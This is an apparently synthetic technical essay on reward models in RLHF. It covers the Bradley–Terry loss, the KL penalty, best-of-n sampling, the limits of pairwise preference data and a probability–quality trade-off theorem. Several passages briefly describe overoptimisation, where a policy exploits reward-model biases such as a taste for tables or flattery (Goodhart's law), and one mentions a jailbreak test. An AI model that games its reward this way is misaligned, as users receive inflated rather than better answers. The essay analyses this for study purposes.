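# Reading Reward Model Scores as Measures of Quality: Helpfulness, Concision and the Assumptions Required

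## Reward models and the claim that they measure quality

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, called the reward or score. To train it, developers of language models have people choose between two responses to the same prompt, then adjust the network until the chosen responses tend to score higher. Comparisons are useful because most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer, while nobody has written a formula for clarity. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method from Atari games in 2017 through summarisation and instruction-following to ChatGPT. OpenAI credited the method by name when it announced ChatGPT.

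High-scoring text is usually the kind of text that people picked, so it is natural to read the score as a measure of quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, makes this reading explicit when it says that developers generally train the model to output a number "proportional to (some aspects of) the quality" of its input. Quality here means how good a response is by the standard that matters for its use. It includes helpfulness, which is how well the response serves the user's needs, and concision, which is saying what is needed without surplus words. A short answer is not concise if it leaves out the one thing the user wanted.

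### From one choice to a score

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. Response A is "100 °C (212 °F)." Response B praises the question, explains that water is essential to life, gives the same figure in its third sentence, repeats it and offers further help. Both are correct. An annotator (a person, paid or not, whose choice supplies a label) picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the label make one preference pair, with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one.

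The responses normally come from the language model that the developers want to improve, after it has learned to answer questions rather than just continue text. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method later developers followed. Annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the same language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number.

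To get from numbers to choices they borrow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the score r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is about 82%. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference.

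Training then compares this probability with what the annotator did. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

with the natural logarithm. The annotator chose A, so the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. Had the annotator chosen B, it would have been −log 0.18, or about 1.70. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, with a push proportional to the probability that the model had put on the other outcome: 0.18 in the first case, 0.82 in the second. One label obviously cannot establish a figure like 82%. The figure comes from pooling many thousands of pairs that share features with this one.

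Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one response over another (Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale), but most training runs, Anthropic's included, keep only which response they preferred. The loss therefore treats a strong preference and a near-tie the same way.

### What developers do with the score

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model in training, known as the policy, writes responses to a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

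E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy wrote to it, E is the average over many of both, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term is a penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over texts has moved from the original one: it is the average, over responses that the new policy writes, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and a response that has become twice as likely as before enters the average with a value of log 2, about 0.69. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Developers want that brake because a policy that pushes the score too hard can reach overoptimisation, where the score climbs and quality does not.

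Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. With the scores above, best-of-2 would return A. Lambert reports that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Developers also use the scores to filter data, typically by generating ten to thirty or more responses per prompt and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring ones.

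The remaining use is automatic evaluation, where the score grades a finished system. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job under different names, since both take in generated text and return a score for how good it is. BLEURT, for example, is a learned metric that researchers validated on machine translation in 2020 and tried as a reward model a year later.

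Several kinds of reward model are in use in 2026. The scalar model described above is still the standard form. Developers also use language models as judges, which read the responses, write out a judgement and end with a verdict or a grade. By Lambert's estimate, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. On the 2025 leaderboard of Malik and colleagues, a scalar model with eight billion parameters came first, at 84.1, and Google's much more general Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, reached 79.5. In rubric-based scoring, a judge model marks the response against a list of criteria for that prompt, which can include concision. In mathematics, coding and other fields where a program can check the result, checkable rewards have largely taken over, and the policy earns its reward when the final answer matches or the tests pass. DeepSeek combined checkable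 and preference-based rewards, training its R1 model mainly on checkable problems and then bringing preference-based reward models back in the last stage for general requests. A checker could not tell the two boiling-point answers apart, since both contain the right figure and would get full marks.

### What annotators chose, what they prefer, what is good

In older kinds of reinforcement learning, the reward can define success. In the textbook task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the learner gets one point for every step the pole stays up. Keeping it up is the whole aim, so the points measure good balancing by definition. RLHF adopted the term and the algorithms, but its reward is an estimate fitted to people's choices. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert complains that the field has treated costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable when they are different things.

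The data record choices that annotators made under written instructions. A choice is evidence of a preference, but the two can differ, a point that Lambert takes from the economist Amartya Sen. The way an interface displays the options can sway people, and so can a long run of similar items. Annotators also disagree with one another, and a single score per response has to average over those disagreements.

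Even a sincere and stable preference does not show that the preferred response is good. An annotator comparing answers about boiling water does not have to use them, and may honestly prefer B because it looks thorough, while a user at the stove wants the number. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative, and that in some comparisons every response is wrong. Gehrmann observes that general reward models also have to account for things beyond output quality, such as whether a response properly refuses a request, and that these judgements depend on the policies of the organisation that built the model. "Good" may therefore already mean "good by this organisation's rules" before annotation begins.

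### Four claims about the score

"The score measures quality" can therefore mean several things, some much easier to defend than others.

The prediction claim, the most modest, is that the score predicts which of two responses annotators like those in the data would choose. It assumes that new prompts, responses and annotators resemble the ones in the training set. For the boiling-point pair, it implies that most such annotators would pick A and, if the probabilities are accurate, that about 82 in 100 would. It implies nothing about which answer is better. If the annotators preferred padded answers, a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would score B higher. Such a preference is plausible. In an illustration from Lambert's lecture, an annotator chooses a longer answer that mentions the Eiffel Tower over the bare answer "Paris."

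The ranking claim is that the score orders responses to the same prompt by quality. It requires the assumptions behind the prediction claim, plus the assumption that the response annotators choose more often is the better one. Under these assumptions, the scores of 2.0 and 0.5 imply that A is the better answer for the user, but not that it is more concise. The score combines accuracy, tone, length, format and the annotator's taste, so a response can score high overall despite a low value on any one of them. A developer who infers concision from the score must also assume that the other factors are equal or cancel out. Best-of-n sampling with a small n relies on little beyond the ranking claim.

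According to the distance claim, the size of a score difference measures how much better one response is, and these differences can be compared across prompts. This requires the extra assumption that the strength of agreement among annotators tracks the size of the difference in quality, on one scale for all prompts. The gap of 1.5 between A and B would then represent the same difference in quality as a gap of 1.5 between two answers about the dose of a medicine, which seems hard to accept. If 95 in 100 annotators prefer an answer without a typing error to the same answer with one, the formula gives a gap of about 2.9, although the difference hardly matters. A serious error that most annotators overlook may produce almost no gap. Developers have tried to add information about the size of the difference in quality. Meta added a margin to the loss for pairs with a strong preference in Llama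 2, then dropped it in Llama 3 after the gains had shrunk.

The distance claim is easy to make without noticing. *RewardBench 2* makes it by using the word "proportional", if the word is taken literally. Some data filters also depend on it. Lambert gives a small example with five prompts and four responses to each, in which a filter keeps the five highest-scoring responses overall. One prompt contributes two responses and another contributes none, because its best response scored only 0.6. This filter makes sense only if a response scoring 0.6 on one prompt is worse than a response scoring 0.7 on another. RLHF depends on distances too, because its objective averages scores over prompts and trades them off against the KL penalty.

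The last claim, the optimisation claim, is that the score still tracks quality in texts selected or trained to score highly. It assumes that the relation between score and quality holds under a search for high scores, including among texts unlike any that annotators compared. Suppose that after many rounds of training, the policy answers the boiling-point question with a response C that scores 6.0. The claim implies that C is a better answer than A. But A already gave the user everything the question asked for, so it is not clear what C could have added to earn four more points. Perhaps it has a warmer tone or a table. A slight bias in the reward model towards tables would do little harm among ordinary responses, since few contain one, but a great deal of harm once training led the policy to exploit it. This is the worry behind Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good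 measure when it becomes a target. The optimisation claim does not need the whole of the distance claim, since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores even when n is very large, but RLHF needs both claims.

Most of the available evidence is relevant to only one or two of the four claims. For instance, high accuracy on new pairs of responses supports the prediction claim but has almost no bearing on the optimisation claim.

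| Kind of evidence | Claim it can test | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Distance; optimisation, under stated assumptions | Whether one number per response can represent people's choices, and what a high reward then implies |
| Studies of the human labels | Ranking | Whether annotators' choices follow quality or something else, such as length |
| Prediction tests | Prediction; ranking, where the right answer is known independently | How often the higher score goes to the response that people chose |
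| Experiments that change one feature of a text | Ranking | Whether padding alone moves the score |
| Experiments that optimise the score | Optimisation | Whether separate judgements of quality keep rising along with the score |
| Observation of deployed assistants | Optimisation | What users meet after such training, with other causes mixed in |

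## Theory of pairwise choice: what a reward can represent

A reward model learns only from choices, so it cannot determine anything that the choices leave undetermined, however many developers collect. Some of these limits follow from the Bradley–Terry formula itself and would remain even if every annotator were careful and honest.

### No common zero across prompts

Suppose two responses to one prompt score 3.0 and 1.0, and two responses to another prompt score 8.0 and 6.0. The difference is 2.0 both times, so for each prompt the predicted chance that an annotator picks the higher-scoring response is σ(2.0), or about 0.88. Subtract 5 from the scores of 8.0 and 6.0 and they become 3.0 and 1.0 as well, without changing a single prediction. More generally, let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the response, and add it to every score for that prompt:

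r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

The c(x) terms cancel in the difference r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂). The loss depends only on such differences, so r and r′ fit the data equally well. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore identify the reward only up to a prompt-dependent constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, proves this and concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, instead of reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

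A score of 8 on one prompt therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a score of 3 on another. The offsets are not random, because the network uses the same weights for every prompt, and they may track something sensible, such as how easy the prompt is. But they come from the architecture, the starting weights and the details of training, and no annotator made a choice that could confirm or correct them.

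This undermines any procedure that ranks responses to different prompts against each other. Lambert describes a filter that keeps the highest-scoring responses from a whole batch of prompts. Adding 1 to all the scores on one prompt could change which responses it keeps. The same problem affects a fixed cut-off, such as keeping every response that scores above 0.7, and comparisons of one system's average score on one set of prompts with another system's average on a different set.

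The term c(x) does not affect a comparison of two systems on the same prompts. It cancels when the developer subtracts one system's score from the other's on each prompt, so it is also absent from the average difference. Nor does it affect which policy has the highest expected reward in RLHF. A policy determines the responses but not the prompts, so adding c(x) changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount.

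Comparisons between responses to different prompts could determine the offsets. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, propose asking annotators for such comparisons. The two responses in these pairs tend to differ more in quality, and the researchers prove, under some assumptions about how quality varies, that annotators would label more of the pairs correctly. But a person may not be able to say whether a correct answer about boiling water is better than a mediocre poem. The experiments don't test this, because they used existing reward models instead of human annotators. Any two responses can be ranked by a reward model's scores, but if the model was trained on same-prompt pairs, its own offsets are arbitrary.

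### A score gap measures agreement

Within one prompt, the gap depends on how many annotators agree. If a share p of them picks one response over the other, solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap gives

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = log(p / (1 − p)).

A trivial flaw that leads 99% of annotators to reject a response yields a reward gap of 4.6. A grave error that few annotators notice, so that only 55% reject the response, yields a gap of 0.2. The trivial flaw therefore lowers the reward 23 times as much. The problem remains even when everyone notices both flaws. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares an obvious spelling mistake with dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly all annotators would prefer the corrected response in either case, so Bradley–Terry gives the two corrections about the same importance.

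Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that every response has one true value, that each annotator perceives this value with a personal bias, and that the annotator picks whichever response seems better. The formula follows if the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses has a standard logistic distribution, with the same spread for every prompt and every pair. The score is therefore measured in units of the scatter in annotators' judgements. If those judgements vary little on spelling and a lot on pharmacology, one unit of reward represents a small difference in value for spelling and a large one for pharmacology. The distance claim requires equal scatter everywhere, which there is little reason to expect. The shape of the distribution also matters. Replacing the logistic with a normal distribution, as in Thurstone's 1927 model, changes the gaps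 above to 2.3 and 0.13 and lowers their ratio from 23 to about 18.

Large gaps are also the hardest to measure. If we estimate that 99% of annotators prefer a response when the true share is 98%, we get a gap of 4.6 instead of 3.9, while mistaking 54% for 55% changes the gap by only 0.04. If every annotator picks the same response, no finite gap fits best, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart until something else limits it.

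In practice nobody observes these shares. Sun and colleagues count more than 26,000 comparisons per chatbot on average on public leaderboards where users compare chatbots, but a response in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison. The network infers the share from pairs with similar features, and how well that works depends on whether the training comparisons cover the ways new responses differ. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) define a measure of this coverage, which they call connectivity. They trained the same small reward model on four public datasets and tested each version on one common test set. Training on SHP led to 78% accuracy, against 74% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has larger score gaps but far worse connectivity. Another reward model labelled the test set, so accuracy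 here means agreement with that model, not with people.

The missing information about importance matters most when a developer has to trade one prompt against another. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one system corrects a critical medical error, worth 100 units to the user, while its rival makes small improvements worth 0.2 units each on two other prompts. The rival wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only data on which response won can always find the best available model. The problem is plainest in a win rate (the share of prompts on which one system scores higher), because it counts every prompt equally. An average score gap weights prompts by agreement instead, which may or may not be an improvement.

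To measure importance directly, five annotators stated how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. Stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than making an ordinary choice. The amounts clustered more tightly and had thinner tails than the logistic distribution that Bradley–Terry assumes. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The comparison favours the first model because it had already seen amounts, and no annotator paid anything, but it suggests that people can report how strongly they prefer a response, which the usual labels omit.

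### Pooling people who disagree

So far every response has had one true value. Suppose instead that readers want different things. 60% of them value a long answer at 1.0 and a short one at 0.9. The other 40% have no time for the long answer, so they value it at 0 and the short one at 1.0. If these readers are the annotators and each picks the response they value more, the long answer wins 60% of the choices. Its reward is therefore higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, even though its mean value is only 0.60, compared with 0.94 for the short answer.

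More data would not reveal the mistake, because a quite different population would make exactly the same choices:

| | Value to 60% of readers (long / short) | Value to 40% of readers (long / short) | Choices won by long | Mean value (long / short) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some readers cannot use the long answer | 1.0 / 0.9 | 0 / 1.0 | 60% | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| Most readers cannot use the short answer | 1.0 / 0 | 0.9 / 1.0 | 60% | 0.96 / 0.40 |

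Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the general theory. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or mood, or the criterion in the instructions. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score that information down, although a minority needs it badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to recover the order of mean values.

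They also prove that the reward model instead ranks responses by their average win rates. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairing and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which happens only when the response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. The predicted average is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a higher score means a higher actual average win rate. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity through several rediscoveries back to the mathematician Zermelo.

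An answer's average win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose the pool also includes a careless copy of the short answer, "100", with the unit missing. If every reader ranks the copy just below the proper short answer, the 40% who prefer the short answer to the long one also prefer the copy to the long one. The average win rates are then 60% for the long answer, 70% for the short answer (40% against the long one, 100% against the copy) and 20% for the copy. Fitting Bradley–Terry to these choices gives scores of 0 for the long answer, 0.31 for the short one and −1.24 for the copy. The short answer now scores higher than the long one, although no reader's preference between them has changed. The fitted scores imply that 58% of readers would pick the short answer over the long one, but only 40% do. Pooling can therefore make the prediction claim false as well as the ranking claim.

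Here the accident favours the answer with the higher mean value. A careless copy of the long answer would instead have tripled its lead, from 0.41 to 1.24. As Halpern and colleagues point out, language models readily produce many versions of one answer that differ only in phrasing or verbosity, so the make-up of the pool reflects the model that generated it as much as the annotators. They report a remedy by Procaccia and co-workers that gives less weight to responses with many near neighbours, though someone still has to decide which responses count as near.

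In the pool with the careless short copy, the long answer beats each rival head to head but does not get the top score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of the Borda count. Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win, would put the long answer first. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers who replace several annotators' labels with the majority label before training are in effect using Copeland's rule. Two teams with the same annotators could therefore rank the long and short answers in opposite orders if only one team takes this step before training. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design loss functions that imitate several voting rules, so that developers can choose the rule deliberately.

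*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much value pooling can lose. Its measure is the ratio of the best achievable mean value to the mean value a method delivers, for the worst possible population. In the 60/40 example, a policy that always gives the long answer has a ratio of 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6. The paper assumes each user chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry formula, with values between 0 and 1 and a sharpness η that sets how reliably users pick what they value more. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a worst-case ratio of at least about η/2. At η = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time, but the worst-case ratio is still at least about 2.5.

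RLHF does worse, with a worst-case ratio of at least about η for large η. Once a KL limit ties the policy to its starting point, the ratio can grow exponentially in η. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win pairwise comparisons against other policies without needing a single score, achieves the minimum of about η/2. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether that guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups of users at once. These results are all worst cases on populations constructed to be difficult, and they don't estimate the loss among real users. The minimum is still informative because it comes from the data and no change of algorithm can remove it.

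### Cycles that no score can fit

Three annotators compare responses A, B and C. Ann cares most about brevity and ranks them A, B, C. Ben cares about tone and ranks them B, C, A. Cleo cares about detail and ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same proportions to show why no reward fits. A two-thirds majority requires a score gap of log 2, about 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle should add up to 3 log 2. But (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) is zero for any scores. The best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, where the true figure is 67%. Ann, Ben and Cleo each have a definite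 order, so the cycle does not show that quality itself is cyclic. One response may well have the highest mean value, but we can't tell which from the majority choices.

When the Bradley–Terry formula cannot fit the choices, training still returns scores, and they look the same as scores from choices it can fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training converges to the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, measured by the average KL divergence between actual and predicted choices, weighted by how often each pair appears. In a simulation, they generated one set of choices that followed Bradley–Terry and another that violated it but had the same closest approximation. With about 131,000 comparisons, the scores in both cases were close to the same target. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points where the formula held and 6.6 points where it didn't.

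It is unclear how common cycles are among real responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives a lower bound on the probability of at least one cycle, and this bound approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But one cycle among thousands of responses would do little harm. Dong and colleagues find that the choice of network also matters. A network that represents two responses identically has to give them the same score, which loses information but also hides any cycle that runs through them. A finer representation loses less information but hides fewer cycles. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

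Limits on the network can make a reward model rank two responses wrongly even when every annotator agrees on which is better. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and co-workers about reward models that add a trainable final layer to a frozen language model. For some datasets, the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference because the same few weights must also fit many other comparisons that have a larger effect on the total loss. Developers usually train the whole network, which gives it more freedom, but later work has extended the theorem to richer classes of reward model.

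### Why order may be enough

Sun and colleagues accept that the Bradley–Terry scale may be wrong but argue that for many purposes this doesn't matter. Best-of-n sampling, for example, picks the same response whether two candidates score 2.0 and 0.5 or 200 and 3. The learned reward therefore only has to put responses in the same order as their true values, a property they call order consistency.

Getting the order right requires much weaker assumptions about annotators. Sun and colleagues drop the assumption of a logistic distribution and assume only that an annotator picks the truly better response with probability at least one half, and that this probability rises with the true difference in value. When the probability is above one half, the more common choice on each pair is the correct one. With enough data, a model that learns to predict the more common choice therefore recovers the true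 order, however the annotators' errors are distributed. Such a model can be trained with Bradley–Terry, or with an ordinary classifier that predicts from a single response whether it won its comparison and whose output serves as the score.

This means the objections about scale don't affect the ranking claim. It also means best-of-n doesn't need the distance claim. A grave error that 55% of annotators catch is no longer a problem, since 55% is a majority.

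The formal guarantee covers fewer cases than the argument. Suppose the reward model disagrees with at most a share δε of the labels, where δ and ε are small, and annotators are highly reliable on all but a share κ of pairs. Then the model orders at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs correctly. Even if κ is zero, this guaranteed share exceeds 50% only if the model disagrees with fewer than one label in 64. In the paper's illustrations, annotators label between 67% and 84% of pairs correctly, and at 84% a perfect ranking would disagree with 16% of the labels. With labels that noisy, the defence has to rely on the unlimited-data argument.

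It also assumes that there is one true value and that annotators judge it correctly more often than not. In the 60/40 example, nobody makes an error, yet the majority picks the answer with the lower mean value. Even with a single true value, a shared taste for length would make annotators choose the worse response more often on certain pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, for mixed populations, the learned reward does rank responses by mean value if individual deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. The 60/40 example violates this condition because readers differ by 0.1 over the short answer and by 1.0 over the long one.

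RLHF maximises an average score, so it depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, and order consistency does not preserve those distances. Suppose one policy always writes responses that score 2, while another writes responses that score 0 and 3 equally often. The first policy has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Cubing every score keeps all the responses in the same order but gives the second policy the higher average, 13.5 against 8. The guarantee also covers only pairs drawn from the language model's ordinary output, so it does not extend the optimisation claim to the unusual responses that a long search can find.

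### Richer labels and richer rewards

Annotators can give more information than a bare choice by marking the better response with an ordinal label such as "slightly better" or "much better". In an ordinal reward model, each label corresponds to a range of perceived gaps between the two responses, so a spelling mistake that everyone calls slight gets a small gap even if nearly all annotators prefer the response without it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a general probabilistic reward model that includes Bradley–Terry as a special case. Ordinal labels improve the distance claim within a prompt, provided that annotators mean roughly the same thing by "slightly". Whitfill and Slocum object that such grades are not true quantities, because a response graded 5 is not five times as good as one graded 1. A grade also cannot reflect an error that the annotator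 missed.

The offsets between prompts also remain undetermined. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning preference strength, still identifies values only up to a constant. According to its analysis, comparisons are meaningful only between responses or features that are connected by similar training comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional reward models account for disagreement by giving each response a range of values, described for instance by a mean and a variance. A response that some annotators love and others reject gets a wide range. The researchers tested these models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. When the two halves are mixed, the criterion each annotator used becomes hidden context. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in value for models trained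 on the helpfulness half alone, 77% for the harmlessness half, and 53% for the mixture. The method therefore detected the conflict without any information about which instruction each annotator had followed.

They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A distributional model that ranked answers by the low end of their score range did so 13% of the time, though its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower, at 66%. A wide range is a sign that a single score would hide a disagreement. It doesn't determine whose view should count, and the theorem about missing information still applies because the model learns from the same comparisons.

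Annotator-specific reward models give each person, or each type of person, a separate score. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) develops one approach. In the 60/40 example, such a model could be used to give the short answer to readers who want it, which would largely remove the conflict. This requires data that links each choice to the person who made it. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of types in a population, while one is not. A developer who still needs a single ranking for everybody must decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Personal Bradley–Terry scores do not settle this, because each person's scale has its own unit, which depends on how inconsistently that person chooses.

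## A theorem about reward read as a theorem about quality

Proofs about reward models take the reward as given, and researchers often restate the results in terms of quality. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) do so openly in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, which makes their paper a good test case. They compare a language model before and after alignment, which here means training to match human preferences, for instance by RLHF. They prove that in large samples of text from the aligned model, the average reward trades off against the average log-probability of the texts under the original model. The proof is sound, but it would hold even if the reward had nothing to do with quality.

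### From the aligned model to the trade-off

Let p(y) be the probability that the original model, called the prior, gives to a text y in reply to some fixed prompt. The ideal aligned model gives the same text the probability

p₊(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r is the reward and β is the weight on the KL penalty. Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The aligned model is therefore the prior with each text's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

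"Ideal" means that no policy does better on the RLHF objective. Rearranging that objective for an arbitrary policy q gives

E[r] − β · KL(q ‖ p) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p₊).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero when q equals p₊ and positive otherwise, so p₊ is the best possible policy.

Suppose there are only three possible texts, and β = 1:

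| Text | Prior p | Reward r | p · exp(r) | Aligned p₊ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

Z is the sum of the fourth column, 2.79. The unchanged model has an objective of 0.70, the average reward under the prior. Always writing the third text would give a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.61, or 0.39. The aligned model reaches log 2.79, or 1.03.

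Taking logarithms of the formula for p₊ turns the product into a sum:

log p₊(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.

Now draw a large number N of texts from the aligned model and average both sides. By the law of large numbers, the average of log p₊(y) settles near its expected value, which is −H, where H is the entropy of the aligned model. (Entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are.) Rearranging gives

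mean log p(y) + mean r(y)/β ≈ log Z − H.

The right-hand side is constant, so among samples that satisfy this equation, those with a higher average reward must have a lower average log-probability under the prior.

For the three texts, H is 1.00, so the constant is about 0.02. The expected reward of 1.35 and the expected log-probability of −1.33 add up to 0.02. Tan and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, to show that the chance of missing the constant by a given margin shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With 10,000 draws from the three-text model, the chance of missing it by 0.05 or more is below 1%. The proof requires the entropy and the variance of log p₊(y) to be finite, which they prove for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They also derive a bound that shrinks exponentially in N.

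### The same theorem for exclamation marks

The derivation does not depend on where r came from. Suppose the three texts are the same sentence with zero, one and two exclamation marks, and r counts the marks. Every number in the table stays the same. The aligned model writes two exclamation marks 53% of the time, and in large samples the average number of exclamation marks trades off against the average log-probability under the prior. This is a probability–quality trade-off only if we assume that the number of exclamation marks measures quality.

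The theorem therefore cannot be evidence that reward measures quality. That has to come from somewhere else. To see how much has to come from elsewhere, write the reward as quality plus error, r = Q + e, where e covers everything the reward model responds to that is not quality. The equation becomes

mean log p(y) + mean Q(y)/β + mean e(y)/β ≈ constant.

Suppose β = 1 and one sample has an average log-probability 0.5 higher than another. Its average reward must then be about 0.5 lower. Its texts could be worse by 0.5, or they could be better by 0.3 but contain less of the flattery that the reward model overrates, which lowers their reward by 0.8. The theorem allows both, and in the second case the sample with the higher probability also has the higher quality.

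To exclude the second case, we must assume that the error is constant, or at least that it does not vary with log p. This strong assumption includes the distance claim, because the theorem concerns averages, and the optimisation claim, because the texts come from a model trained to score highly on this reward.

### Two experiments and a reversed correlation

Tan and colleagues first tested the result on a toy model with 1,000 arbitrary objects in place of texts. They drew the aligned model's probabilities at random, made the prior by rescaling them and adding noise, and defined the reward as log(p₊/p). They then built 1,000 corpora (samples) of 100,000 draws each. Across the corpora that met the theorem's condition, average reward and average log-probability had a correlation of −0.92. The trade-off appeared even though the experiment used no words or human judgments, which makes it a computational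 version of the exclamation-mark case.

The second experiment used real language models with seven billion parameters from Meta's Llama 2 family. The researchers took 1,000 prompts and had the aligned model write two replies to each under 25 sampling schemes, which differed in how they picked each next token. Some used a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. All truncated the choice, for example to the 30 or 50 most likely tokens. The prior supplied a log-probability for each reply, and the reward model a score. Across corpora, the correlation between log-probability and score was −0.93.

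Across single texts, however, the sign was positive. The rank correlation between log-probability and reward was +0.43 in the toy model and +0.38 for Llama 2. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises when a relation within groups runs the opposite way to the relation between groups, and a small invented case is enough to produce it:

| Sampling scheme | Log-probabilities of two replies | Their rewards | Averages |
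|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | −50 and −30 | 0 and 2 | −40 and 1 |
| High temperature | −70 and −50 | 1 and 3 | −60 and 2 |

In each row, the likelier reply has the higher reward, and across all four replies the correlation between log-probability and reward is about +0.3. But the row with the higher average log-probability has the lower average reward.

The reversal depends on how the texts are grouped. If every corpus were an independent sample from one model, the correlation between the two averages would be the same as the correlation across single texts, and averaging could not reverse it. In the toy experiment, the researchers built corpora across the whole range of average log-probability, including very improbable ones, and computed the correlation for those near the constant. In the Llama 2 experiment, the groups are the sampling schemes. For each scheme, the researchers made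 2,000 corpora, each by resampling 200,000 times from the same 2,000 replies. Averages over so many draws barely differ within a scheme, so the 50,000 points behind the correlation of −0.93 amount to about 25 distinct ones.

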